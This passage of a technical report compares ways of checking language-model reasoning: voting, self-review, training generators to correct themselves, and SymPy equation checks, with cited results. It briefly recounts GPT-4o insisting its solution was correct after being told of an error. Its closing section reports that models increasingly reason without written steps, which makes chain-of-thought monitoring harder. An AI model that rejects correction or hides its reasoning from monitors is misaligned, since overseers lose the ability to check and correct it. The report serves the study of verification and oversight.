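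Voting with 30 samples used about 1.6 times as many total tokens as the verification system. It answered 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were correct. On easier MATH problems, where 93–97% of the generator's first answers were already correct, certification raised accuracy by at most 4.8 percentage points and left 13–27% of attempts without an answer.

Many answers were missing because the system failed to build a valid chain of steps for the judges to check. This happened in 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion in a diagnostic run with a weaker setup. Counting declined answers alone can therefore make the verifier seem too strict, because the count includes these failures in the conversion into steps.

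Unlike voting, step checking returns an argument that a person can inspect along with the answer. This would be a good reason to use more computation if the argument were reliable, but when Gupta and colleagues had outside models review the certified chains without the answer key, the models accepted only 61–68% of them. No person checked these reviews, and some rejections may have come from details missing in the version the models saw.

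Unlike step checking, voting also requires answers that can match exactly across samples, such as numbers or option letters. Two correct proofs rarely match word for word, and two correct SQL queries can look quite different, though a program can compare their results.

### Asking the generator to check again

The simplest check is to ask the generator to review its own work. Elimelech and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) among early studies which found that, without outside feedback, this can fail to improve accuracy and can even lower it.

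*LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2024) gives its main result in its title. That result supports designs like *REFINER*, in which the verifier finds the faulty step and leaves the repair to the generator.

Knowing the location of a mistake isn't always enough to correct it, however. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a problem on which GPT-4o could keep responding that its solution was correct even after they told it that line 1 contained a mistake. This is one example from an older model, but it shows that a generator may reject a correct error report.

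Reasoning models have changed the comparison because they recheck their work without being asked. How much this helps is disputed. In Jia and Mu's experiments with altered steps, a reasoning-trained model recovered much more often than an ordinary one, so at least some of the rechecking works. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses which concluded that most of this checking is "fake", meaning that it has little effect on the final answer. But a low rate of changed answers doesn't prove that the checks are useless, because a check that confirms a correct step should leave the answer unchanged.

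Chen and colleagues also had a small ordinary model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, judge its own solutions, and used a program to add the verdicts to a majority vote. On four test sets, the verdicts changed accuracy by +0.2, 0.0, −0.1 and −3.6 points, so the model was evidently poor at judging its own work.

Training a model to solve problems better didn't reliably make it better at judging solutions. Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and tested how well each could judge another model's solutions. The smallest model's judging accuracy stayed at about 46%, which is below chance. Accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle model and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest.

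A developer who uses a reasoning model already pays for some checking, because the model checks some of its own work as it generates. A separate verifier has to catch the errors that the model missed, which are probably harder to detect than the errors of older generators.

### Training the generator to correct itself

Developers can train the generator to notice and repair its own mistakes as it writes, instead of training a second model to find them. Ye and colleagues tested both approaches on artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others, and they kept the arithmetic easy. In one problem, the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of two other quantities. The most common mistake on this task is to start calculating a quantity, such as the number of film studios, before working out the quantities it depends on.

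The first method resembles a step verifier with resampling. A lightly modified copy of the generator predicts whether a quantity is ready to be calculated. After each sentence, if the copy predicts that the quantity isn't ready, the program deletes the sentence and generates it again, up to ten times per solution. On problems longer than any in training, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

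The detector noticed only about 60% of the generator's mistakes. The result is surprising because the detector was right about 99% of the time overall, but that figure covers every quantity in a problem, and most are easy to classify. A perfect detector improved the results considerably. Regeneration must have been a weakness too. If it had repaired every mistake the detector caught, accuracy might have reached about 91%, so many new attempts probably failed.

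The second method needs no detector. Ye and colleagues inserted mistakes into the training solutions, following each with a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. At the highest setting, they inserted a mistake before each step with probability one half. A model trained from scratch on this data reached 95% on the same long problems, compared with 78% for a model trained on the same amount of error-free text.

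Training on inserted mistakes did not teach the model to make them. When a fifth of the steps in the training data had an inserted mistake, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Even with the highest share of mistakes, it went back only two to four times. Excluding the wrong steps from the training loss was unnecessary.

The mistakes don't have to be very realistic either. Inserting a later step from the same solution too early worked nearly as well as using carefully designed errors. A simple program can do this without analyzing the solution.

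These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose models learned to correct artificial errors but missed most of their own. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, while Ye and colleagues included corrections in the original training. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on error-free text, using small weight updates, it did not learn to correct itself well. Updating all the weights worked, but took about as much training as starting again.

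The 95% figure is therefore hard to apply to an existing model. It also comes from models trained on a single artificial task with essentially one kind of mistake. The resampling method used a detector built from the generator, so the experiment doesn't show that retry data would beat a good independent verifier.

Chen and colleagues trained existing models by rewarding them for judging solutions correctly. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. The program dropped problems on which all eight solutions were wrong and selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The model then judged these and received a reward for each correct verdict, but none for solving problems.

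It got better at solving them anyway. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens per solution in brackets:

| Generator | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

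Training to judge gave about the same accuracy as training to solve, with much shorter solutions (about a quarter as long for the largest model). Chen and colleagues think the model learned when a check was needed and stopped making pointless ones. As evidence, they report that when models were given partly written solutions with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1, the model trained to judge reached the right answer most often. Those mistakes were artificial, so the test may overstate how well the model catches its own.

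Ordinary training improved the smallest model only slightly, so matching that result is not a demanding test. With a majority vote on MATH problems, the model scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The averages also hide some cases where training to judge did worse. On AIME 2025, the 7B model scored 11.7% after training to judge, compared with 18.1% after training to solve.

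After the smallest model was trained to judge solutions, adding its verdicts on its own solutions to a majority vote raised accuracy by 3.4, 1.4 and 1.2 points on three test sets and made no difference on the fourth. The untrained model's verdicts had not helped on any of these four sets. But generating verdicts takes extra computation, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether using it to generate more samples would have raised accuracy as much.

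A generator that corrects itself uses less compute at run time than a generator with a verifier, because only one model has to run. However, the misunderstandings that cause its errors also affect its checks. A developer also needs access to the generator's weights to train it to correct itself, whereas a separate verifier can check the output of a model available only through a paid service.

### Checking equations with a program

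For some steps, no model has to make a judgement at all. Elimelech and colleagues check equations with SymPy, a free computer algebra system, while the generator is still writing. Their method works as follows:

1. A program scans the new text for completed equations. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
2. It skips definitions, trivial statements and most equations that set a condition to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0.
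3. SymPy calculates both sides, trying several values for any variables, and compares the results.
4. If the two sides differ, the program deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a message. The message begins with "Wait", reports that the line is wrong and gives the two conflicting values.
5. The generator continues from there. The program interrupts at most three times per problem.

If SymPy can't evaluate an equation or takes too long, the generator continues. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the generator seldom writes much more before an interruption. The program deleted fewer than 16 tokens per answer on average.

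Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each:

| Generator | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Extra tokens | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% | 42% |

For Qwen3-30B, this removed 15% of the wrong answers. The improvement for Qwen3-4B is less certain, and the number of problems it solved on all five attempts rose only from 254 to 255. All the gains came from answers where the checker found a fault, while accuracy on the rest stayed about the same.

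The checker uses only 6% more tokens, while self-consistency needs at least three full solutions for a useful vote. The checker also needs no training data, and the same program works with any generator that writes out its equations.

About half or more of Qwen3-30B's interruptions would have come in answers that were going to be right. Without checks, the model got 38% of its answers wrong, and the checker found a fault in at most 72% of any model's wrong answers. Wrong answers with a detected fault were therefore at most 27% of the total, but the checker would have interrupted more than half of all answers. Some of the unnecessary interruptions presumably caught real slips that the generator would have fixed or that didn't matter. Others may have been false alarms. For instance, √(x²) = x is true if the problem says that x is positive, but SymPy would reject it after trying a negative value.

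Overall accuracy still rose, probably because the program only flags discrepancies. A generator that was right can restate its result and continue. A corrector that overwrote steps, half of them unnecessarily, would need to be very good at rewriting to raise accuracy.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the algebra. An instruction to wait and redo a line might sometimes help even if it came at random. Elimelech and colleagues did not test this, which they could have done by interrupting the model equally often at random points.

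About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that it solved on some attempts but not others. It improved little on problems that it had always failed, since correcting an algebra error doesn't help when the model is missing a key idea.

The checker tests each equation by itself, without reference to the problem. In the example of the two books and a pen, it would catch 2 × 12 = 26. In the example of the class of 28, where the generator wrongly assumed that two fifths of the pupils were boys, it would accept 2/5 × 28 = 11.2, because the arithmetic is correct. It can't detect a misread question, a bad strategy or a false premise behind a correct calculation. Prover9 has a similar limitation in logic.

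A trained verifier is most worth using for these remaining errors, since it can compare a step with the problem. Running the program first would reduce the verifier's workload, but with fewer errors left to find, a larger share of the steps it flags would be correct.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Step verifiers, self-checks and algebra programs can examine only the steps that a generator writes down, and models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on tests of new models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models that the institute had tested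 earlier was about 6 minutes.

The trend will probably continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better text prediction. Some changes to a model's architecture also strengthen this ability. Developers pursue better prediction for its own sake, so they may increase unwritten reasoning without intending to.

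If a generator goes straight from the problem to the answer, a step verifier can judge only the answer, and there are no intermediate steps to correct during generation. The generator can still write out its steps when asked, and if they form a complete proof, a verifier can check the proof no matter how the generator found it. If the written steps leave gaps, the verifier must reconstruct the missing reasoning (which may be as hard as solving the problem), accept the gap, or reject a step that may be correct.

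Translation into logic and SQL is less prone to this problem because the formulas and clauses are the output itself, so the generator has to write them down no matter how it arrived at them.
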